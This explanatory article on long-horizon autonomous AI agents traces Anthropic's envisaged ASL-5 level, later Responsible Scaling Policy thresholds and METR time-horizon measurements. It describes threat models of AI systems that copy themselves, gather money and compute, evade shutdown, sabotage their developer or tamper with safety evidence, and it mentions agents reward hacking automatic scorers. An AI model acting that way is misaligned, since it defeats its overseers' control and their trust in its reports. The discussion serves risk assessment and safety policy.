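# Long-horizon autonomous AI agents that accumulate resources, and the envisaged ASL-5 threshold

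## What ASL-5 was meant to mark, and what replaced it

A long-horizon autonomous AI agent is an AI system that could pursue a goal for months or years with little or no human direction. AI safety research pays particular attention to agents that pursue a goal their makers did not intend and gather money, computing power and access along the way, because these help with almost any goal. ASL-5, short for AI Safety Level 5, is a label from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, for systems more dangerous than any it felt able to describe when it drew up a scale of risk in 2023. Anthropic never adopted a definition of ASL-5, and by 2026 it had stopped using numbered levels to plan safeguards for future systems.

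An agent here means an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to bring about an outcome, choosing each action in light of earlier results. Many agents are language models run in a loop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this loop in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, using Claude's ability to operate a computer as his example. The software gives the model a screenshot, the model responds with a place to click or a key to press, and the software carries that out and returns the next screenshot. The loop can repeat indefinitely, but the model's reliability limits how long it can run. In late 2024, Amodei still warned users against leaving Claude to run alone for minutes at a time.

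An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Misalignment does not imply malice, and it is distinct from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person asks. Anthropic (2023) made the same distinction in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, which listed "autonomy and replication" alongside misuse as a source of catastrophe. The concern was that models might become autonomous enough to proliferate and, because methods for steering them are imperfect, act against the wishes of the people who made or used them, even if nobody intended harm.

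An agent's resources are anything that lets it do more: money, computing power, access to systems, information, copies of itself, and human or AI helpers. An agent can use one kind to get another. It can rent computing power with money, use that power to run more copies of itself, and have the copies bring in more money through paid work or fraud. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes this loop, with systems that earn their own revenue and spend it on running copies of themselves, on a large scale and in a way that people would find hard to shut down.

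### The safety levels of 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each AI level calls for stricter security and safety measures than the one below it. The number formally refers to the measures, though Anthropic also allowed "an ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model whose capabilities call for ASL-3 measures. The analogy fails at the top of the scale because the higher AI levels concerned systems that nobody had built, whereas the most dangerous pathogens already exist and regulators can write rules for them. Anthropic compared setting the levels to building an aeroplane while flying it.

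Under the scheme, if tests show that a model has a given dangerous capability, Anthropic must have the matching safeguards in place or else pause training or hold the model back. Amodei explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he thought the risks were approaching quickly but had not arrived, and that heavy restrictions on plainly harmless models would discredit the warnings. An if-then rule lets a company postpone those restrictions until someone can show that a model is dangerous, provided that the rule leaves a margin for error.

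In 2023 Anthropic tried to quantify that margin. It committed to testing a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which measures both the computation used in training and improvements in training methods, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them while still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. Because this buffer was larger than the gap between tests, a model should not have been able to reach the danger point undetected. If a model triggered a test before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff determined whether the test had been too cautious. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down access to its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, then consider deleting them.

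Anthropic defined only the lower levels. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Catastrophe at that time meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. ASL-2 was for the models of the day, including Claude 2, that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were too unreliable for the signs to matter much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of replicating on its own. Anthropic took the second condition to mean passing half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. The capability counted even if it appeared only after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training, since a thief could afford that much. Anthropic expected that an ASL-3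 model would probably be unable to persist in the real world or get past even simple barriers around its own weights.

For ASL-4 Anthropic offered what it described as an early guess. Any of three developments might put a model there:

- AI models become the main source of national-security risk in a major field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- A model can clearly copy itself, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, yet "focused human intervention" can still stop or control it.
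- A model is so useful for AI research that its stolen weights would give a malicious AI programme an enormous boost.

Anthropic described such a system as better than the best humans in some areas of concern but not all, and as lacking some of what it would need to hold out for long against organised opposition. Under the safeguards it sketched, stealing the weights should be prohibitively expensive for a state, even one helped by many employees and the model itself. The company should also be able to make an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine its safeguards or cause a large-scale catastrophe.

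In a single sentence of the policy, Anthropic suggested that systems able to "survive in the long-term against concerted human resistance", or to automate scientific research entirely, "might be classed above ASL-4", but it disclaimed any attempt to define such levels. It wrote of "levels" in the plural and did not tie the description to ASL-5. The "ASL-5+" row in the policy's summary table contains only an ellipsis. Anthropic expected even its guesses about ASL-4 to change a good deal, and no later version of the policy turned this speculation into a definition. Anthropic did, however, promise to write tests for ASL-5 before it trained any ASL-4 model.

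The sentence takes most of its meaning from the guess about ASL-4, under which a model could already copy itself, gather resources and keep running unless people made a determined effort to stop it. Gathering resources does not separate ASL-4 from the level above, so the difference is whether an organised effort could stop the model. That depends as much on people as on the system, including how early they notice, how well they can trace the copies, and whether the firms that rent out computers and move money cooperate. A system might therefore count as unstoppable one year and stoppable the next without changing. The other half of the sentence, about whether an AI system can do all of science without people, concerns the work the system can do and does not depend on human resistance.

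### Bowman's and Amodei's descriptions

Two people at Anthropic later described ASL-5 in more detail. In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group there, published *The Checklist*, an essay on what the company would have to get right as its models approached and passed human ability. The essay centers on "transformative AI", meaning AI that could do any job a person can do remotely, including AI research. Bowman described the work before models reach that point as preparation. Models that have reached it without being dramatically superhuman would be at ASL-4, and people could still roughly follow what they do. ASL-5 precautions would be needed once models are "broadly superhuman". Such models might use strategies that people struggle to understand and act faster than people can respond. Bowman doubted that anyone could recover from a major error at that stage.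 He thought that if adequate safeguards existed by then, it would probably be because earlier AI systems had greatly sped up safety research.

Bowman presented this as his opinion. The essay did not bind Anthropic, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. He also noted that his scheme assumes risk will rise in step with general capability, whereas the safety levels depend on how much protection a system warrants, which may not increase with its capability.

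A company that reserved its strongest protections for ASL-5, as Bowman described it, might apply them too late. They would likely be needed earlier, once a model could replace any remote worker. Such a model could also replace AI researchers, which Bowman thought might lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. Even before anything broadly superhuman existed, the model's weights would be extremely valuable to a thief, and any hidden flaw in its aims could carry over into the systems it helped to build.

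Amodei described ASL-5 in passing during a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, after going through the lower levels. He said that at ASL-5 models "could exceed humanity in their ability to do any of these tasks", referring to the dangers he had just listed, which were cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and a model's capacity to act, or to speed up AI research, on its own. It is unclear whether a model must surpass humanity at all of these tasks or only one, and whether "humanity" means the best individual or everybody working together, which would be a far higher bar.

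A system could meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. An agent no cleverer than a competent engineer might survive concerted resistance, without being superhuman at anything, if it had spread through thousands of badly secured servers, paid its own bills and kept spare copies where investigators are slow to look. A model that does all of science better than people do would satisfy the remark about automating research and perhaps Bowman's description too, but people could still stop it if it ran in one guarded data centre under operators willing to cut the power. Amodei's words might even cover a model that designs weapons better than any laboratory but cannot keep itself running.

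A system with one of these abilities might soon gain the others, since a superhuman researcher could learn to evade shutdown and a well-hidden agent could improve itself. But the claim that one ability leads to the others needs separate evidence, which the ASL-5 label cannot provide.

### From levels to thresholds

Anthropic had changed what the ASL numbers meant by the time of Amodei's interview. Under the second version of the RSP, which took effect on October 15, 2024, "ASL" refers only to groups of safeguards, and a separate list of "Capability Thresholds" states which abilities require which safeguards. A description such as "able to survive concerted resistance" would therefore have belonged to a threshold, and ASL-5 could only have meant the safeguards required at that threshold.

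In 2023, early signs of autonomous replication were enough to trigger ASL-3. In 2024, Anthropic replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt closer testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically tighten the safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required ASL-3 protection.

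Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D). A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely at Anthropic, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic defined that acceleration as a gain of about 1,000-fold in a single year for the world's most capable model, which is roughly two years of growth at the 2018–2024 rate. It estimated that over that period the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of roughly 35-fold a year, or about 1,200-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, so the total is uncertain.

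Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on March 31, 2025, gave each of these abilities its own name. "AI R&D-4" was the automation of an entry-level researcher's work, and "AI R&D-5" was the dramatic acceleration of AI development. AI R&D-5 is easy to confuse with ASL-5 because of the shared numeral, but it names a capability. It required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to stop states from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic thought that something stricter might prove necessary but did not specify it.

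The same version withdrew Anthropic's promise to write tests for each level before reaching the one below, which had kept ASL-5 on the agenda. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not come naturally grouped in discrete levels. This is a fair reason, since a single ASL-5 would have had to cover surviving resistance, automating science and surpassing humanity, which might not arrive together. Anthropic instead undertook to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but it was no longer obliged at any point to state what it would do about a system that people could not stop.

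Anthropic was meanwhile shifting its attention from models that escape to models that misbehave where they are. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, part of the reason was that the danger from a model at AI R&D-4 is that AI systems will carry out sabotage inside the company on their own, which generally does not depend on anyone stealing the model.

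On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on the web page where it logs changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### The rewrite of 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For each capability threshold, the new version lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do in one column, and what it recommends for the whole industry in another. Neither column contains a safety level beyond those already in use. Instead of listing controls for ASL-4 or ASL-5, Anthropic calls on developers to make "a strong argument" that a particular harm will not occur. It also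 committed to publishing Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, every three to six months. The first is dated February 2026.

In an appendix to version 3.4 of the policy, in force from July 8, 2026, Anthropic still uses the levels to describe the protections it maintains for existing models. For future capabilities, it found lists of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should make and which actors the argument should address. ASL-5 only ever applied to future capabilities, so it has no role in the policy under this approach.

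Bowman had similarly expected that from ASL-4 onwards nobody would be able to list in advance the tests a system must pass, and that developers would have to assemble a safety case, a body of evidence that a system is safe in given circumstances. He also proposed judging any such policy by what he called the LeCun Test, in which another developer adopts the policy and puts someone in charge who thinks the risks are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that outsiders can see. A policy that relies on arguments does badly on this test unless someone independent assesses them, because a manager who sees no danger will accept weak ones. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would like third parties eventually to decide which arguments are adequate.

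Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two bear on autonomous agents. One of these, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" (listed in version 3.0 as "High-stakes sabotage opportunities"), applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for subterfuge and for pursuing goals autonomously. It must also be plausible that these systems could, if directed to do so deliberately or by accident, commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

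Anthropic's main example is a model used widely inside an AI company, where it could influence how the company trains the next model and tamper with the evidence about that model's safety. The developer should make a strong case that this sabotage will not happen. At first, it may be enough to show that its systems are not capable of it. As that becomes harder to show, the case would have to draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring of internal use, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive or manipulate.

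This threshold is far lower than long-term survival against human resistance. An agent needs only moderate autonomy to meet it, and it doesn't have to acquire anything because the company has already given it the access it would use. On this view, the first resources to matter are those that people give AI systems in the ordinary course of work.

"Automated R&D in key domains" is the closest successor to the 2023 remark about automating science. It covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but currently tests only for AI research. It would treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at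 a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically and automation was the probable cause.

A dramatic acceleration means "double the rate of progress". For example, Anthropic supposes that in an ordinary year the computation used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In general, if effective scale ordinarily grows by a factor of *g* each year, meeting the test requires a factor of about *g*². Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

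Progress must also run at double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Version 3.4 settled how to treat a case in which AI tools only make up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. If effective scale would grow only threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools contribute another factor of three, total growth is ninefold, the same as before. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but Anthropic would not regard this as a dramatic acceleration, because steady progress gives no strong reason to expect a runaway. The company intends the threshold to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement,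 in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. It admits that this has been hard to turn into a test, as its revisions show. The February text spoke of compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one, an April revision clarified that this referred to AI capabilities in aggregate, and the July revision changed the threshold again.

No threshold in version 3.4 concerns replication, earning money, or survival after an escape. The policy does not single out an agent running on rented computers outside any company's control, though this is the case that the 2023 sentence most readily brings to mind. One defence of the omission is that a developer can only apply safeguards to models it still holds, so a rule that took effect after a model had proved able to withstand everyone would come too late. That defence works only if such a model crosses an earlier threshold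 in time, and those thresholds instead measure the chance of sabotage from inside and the speed of research.

### The dispute over pausing

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level. Version 3.0 dropped that general promise, a change Transformer covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

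The commitments that remain in Anthropic's version 3.4 depend on what competitors do. If the company has built or is about to build a model past the automated R&D threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make similarly strong arguments, it will match their standard, and delay if it must. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race against a careless rival, although a promise to pause would matter most when rivals are close behind, because pausing would then put it at the greatest disadvantage.

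Anthropic replies that safety among developers is a collective-action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what all of them do. If one developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. In February 2026 the company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but said it looked likely enough to prepare for.

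This reasoning predated the rewrite. Since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. A few weeks after the footnote appeared, Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that some of these dangers remain if three out of five companies are safe and the other two are not. He concluded that the industry needed a uniform standard from outside, because nobody could trust companies to keep to voluntary plans on their own.

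Amodei's conclusion supports the claim that a lone pause would achieve little, but it also gives outsiders good reason to discount the softer commitments that replaced the pause, which are just as voluntary. Any developer can make the collective-action argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause. The loss critics describe is harder to measure than it seems, though, because the footnote had already made the old promise conditional, and a company under heavy commercial pressure might have invoked that footnote.

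Anthropic attached some checks to the new arrangement. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report justifying that decision needs explicit approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a say in its governance. If a report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must see the fuller text and comment publicly. Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that the company may pause in cases its commitments do not cover.

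### Thresholds at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other developers have set different thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, addresses misalignment through "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to work out its own situation and pursue a goal by stealth. A model reaches the first level of concern when these abilities are strong enough that, without extra precautions, the company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. At that level, the company proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which helps only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

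The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set binding thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Its highest threshold for self-improvement included a generational advance in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This speed test was more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication were listed separately as "research categories", which OpenAI planned to study but had not yet set thresholds for.

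## What pursuing a goal for years would require

OpenAI's "long-range autonomy" and the more common term "long-horizon" can each refer to four different properties. Task length is the amount of work in a task, measured by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. Running time is how long the software keeps running. Planning horizon is how far ahead an agent considers the consequences of its choices. Goal persistence is keeping the same aim across sessions, interruptions, copies and changes to the model.

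Each of these can occur without the others. A customer-service agent may run for a year, handling only requests that would take a person ten minutes or less. A coding agent may finish a job that would take an engineer two days in an hour or two, and then stop. A model that recommends a pension plan in a single reply weighs consequences forty years away, but the reply takes seconds and the model keeps no aim afterwards. A computer worm can copy itself between machines for years, with the same instructions in every copy, without planning anything.

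An agent that built up money and computing power over years against people's wishes would need a good deal of all four. Researchers have measured task length far more thoroughly than the other three, and popular statements about how long AI can work on its own usually refer to task length. The planning horizon matters mostly for motives, since an agent that gives no weight to next year has little reason to save for it.

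### Task length in human hours

The standard measure is a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

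METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as new models appear, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

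METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the regression uses the logarithm of the human time, so the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

where *t* is the human time, T50 is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = T50 the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon, T80, is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

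The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and an agent's running time may be much shorter, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many small jobs does not raise an agent's horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. In a task that METR counts as long, the later steps depend on what the earlier ones revealed, as when an engineer debugs a complex system and each repair exposes another fault.

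The table gives a selection from the series. The first five rows are estimates that METR (2026) published in January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in May.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
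| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had raised some recent values by up to a fifth, so the January figures for the later models are somewhat too high.

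The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the start date. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (usually rounded to seven months), 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models and is sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's older suite of 170 tasks gave 109 days for the same period. When METR moved to 228 tasks, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

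An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual workers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error in the doubling time, which would arise if the stronger workers had tended to take the harder tasks.

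### Measurements above 16 hours

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks and completes others, and by early 2026 the best models were failing too few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

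When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's figure of "at least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound set by the limits of the test suite. METR's 80% figure for the same model, 3 hours 6 minutes, is more reliable because METR has more tasks in that range.

METR has since extended the suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the next round of measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates, so the week-long horizon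 reported in late 2026 is less precise than the hour-long one from early 2025.

### Extrapolating to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times a 16-hour horizon, or almost exactly seven doublings. Starting in spring 2026, seven doublings would take about 20 months at 89 days each, ending around the end of 2027; 28 months at four months each, ending in summer 2028; and 49 months at seven months each, ending in spring 2030. A 40-hour horizon in September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra, would reach 2,000 hours in spring 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

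These dates assume that the doubling time will stay the same, and nobody knows whether it will. METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because METR had seen no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives a reason to expect slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the recent pace to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that training takes up a sizable share of the computing budget, developers can no longer multiply it so quickly. The 3.6-month figure from November shows no sign of such a slowdown so far.

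A second doubt is how well the hours represent real work, since METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. None involves dealing or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few include penalties for mistakes. An agent trying to earn money and stay hidden would face all three conditions at once.

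METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth, though with less robust data. The horizons differed widely between fields, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent could therefore have a year-long horizon in programming but a horizon of only days or hours in another field, such as negotiation.

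Data from inside AI companies point to much shorter horizons on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated 80% horizons of about nine minutes for tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. These are 41 and 33 times shorter than the horizons extrapolated from METR's series. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project might be as much as ten times faster, so a job that METR would call ten hours long might count as one hour inside the company. Messier tasks could explain the remaining factor of three or four.

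The extrapolation depends heavily on its starting point. Starting from 16 minutes, reaching an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours would take about 13 doublings, or over three years even at 89 days per doubling. Naam argues that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four or five months of data from one company are too little to establish a growth rate, but they are evidence against applying METR's fastest rate to work outside its tests.

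### A constant rate of failure

Half the time is also a poor standard for an agent that must get through a whole year. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to convert one level of reliability into another in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with T50 as the half-life:

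S(t) = 2^(–t / T50)

If a long task were a chain of small steps and any failed step ruined the whole, an agent would succeed about a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long as its T50, and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long. Ord found that this pattern fitted METR's early data fairly well, but he left open whether it would hold for other kinds of work.

Setting S to 0.8 gives T80 = 0.32 × T50. An agent would therefore need a T50 of about 6,200 hours, roughly three working years, to be 80% reliable over 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours would take 8.6 doublings, which adds five to eleven months to the three dates above.

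METR's figures don't fit Ord's formula, which predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for GPT-5 on the older suite as 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.18. For Mythos Preview the ratio is at most 0.19, since its 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would raise that upper limit to 0.25, still below the predicted 0.32. Both agents fail more often on short tasks than Ord's formula predicts from their performance on long ones.

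OpenAI's internal figures show the same flattening. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the failure rate were constant over time, they would succeed on 0.46 × 0.46 = 21% of tasks twice as long, but the reported rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, while the reported rate was 13%. The comparison is rough because longer tasks may also differ in kind.

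The flattening has two likely explanations. An agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because it has settled on a sound approach or can fix its earlier mistakes. Or tasks of equal length may differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate over such a mixture falls quickly at first, as the impossible tasks drop out, and then slowly. If differences in difficulty explain most of the flattening, an agent might well complete some year-long projects but have no chance of completing others, however often it tried.

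The two curves give similar predictions near the measured range but very different ones far beyond it. With T50 at 16 hours, Ord's formula gives a 2,000-hour task a success rate of 2^(–125), or about 1 in 10^38. METR's logistic curve, with β set at 0.84 to match the ratio for Mythos Preview, gives 1.7%. No experiment has tested either prediction. If the ratio of 0.19 held, 80% reliability over a working year would require a T50 of more than 10,000 hours.

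### What error-checking changes

Ord's chain contains no repairs, but people working on long projects constantly make mistakes and correct most of them. Suppose a 2,000-hour project divides into 125 stages of 16 hours, and each attempt at a stage succeeds half the time. The agent checks its work after each attempt and tries the stage again if it notices a failure. If it misses a failure, the fault affects everything built on that stage and ruins the project.

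Let *d* be the share of failures that the agent notices, and P the chance that it eventually gets a stage right. The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. With probability d/2 it fails and the agent notices, which puts the agent back where it started, with the same chance P as before. So

P = 1/2 + (d/2) × P

and therefore P = 1 / (2 – d). The whole project succeeds with probability P^125.

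If the agent notices 90% of its failures, the project succeeds about once in 150,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 29% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 88% of the time. To succeed in four projects out of five, the agent can miss no more than about one failure in 560. It needs about two attempts per stage on average, and an agent that works several times faster than a person has time for the retries. In this model, a system with no better than even odds on a two-day task could finish a year's project if it almost never mistook bad work for good.

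The calculation is generous in several ways. Retrying helps only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success, and METR's results for GPT-5 show that this is often untrue. If a third of the stages were of a kind that an agent always fails, it would have to find a way round about 42 of them in a project of 125 stages. A second copy of the model may also miss the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some failures, such as alerting a bank's fraud team, also cannot be undone the way a change to code can.

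How close an agent can come to noticing 99.9% of its failures depends on the work. It can check a program by running tests, though tests miss some failures. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement, and an agent that cannot tell a good plan from a plausible one will not notice that it should retry. In METR's November tests, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own use, and its staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, the staff judged none of them good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

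Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun, Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that required no planning or knowledge. The researchers gave a model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they told it which words to look up, and it added their numbers to a running total. Accuracy fell as the turns went on, even for models that were almost perfect at the start. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors afterwards. This happened with larger models too, but mostly not with models that reasoned at length before answering.

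The same paper explains why small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. Without error correction, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes feasible tasks ten times longer, though the improvement may look small to someone watching only the error rate.

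### Memory and learning on the job

A language model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each step of an agent's work adds 2,000 tokens of commands, results and reasoning, a window of a million tokens holds 500 steps. An agent working for months would fill it many times over, so it has to keep notes or summaries outside the window and read them back when it needs them.

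In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu, Shubhangi Upasani and colleagues showed how a model can lose useful information when it rewrites its own notes. They had a model keep a running document of lessons while it worked through tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps. When the model rewrote the whole document after each task, it at one point compressed 18,282 tokens of notes into 122. Its accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it scored with no notes. The researchers then had agents add and amend individual entries instead, and these agents scored about 10% higher on average than the strongest alternatives.

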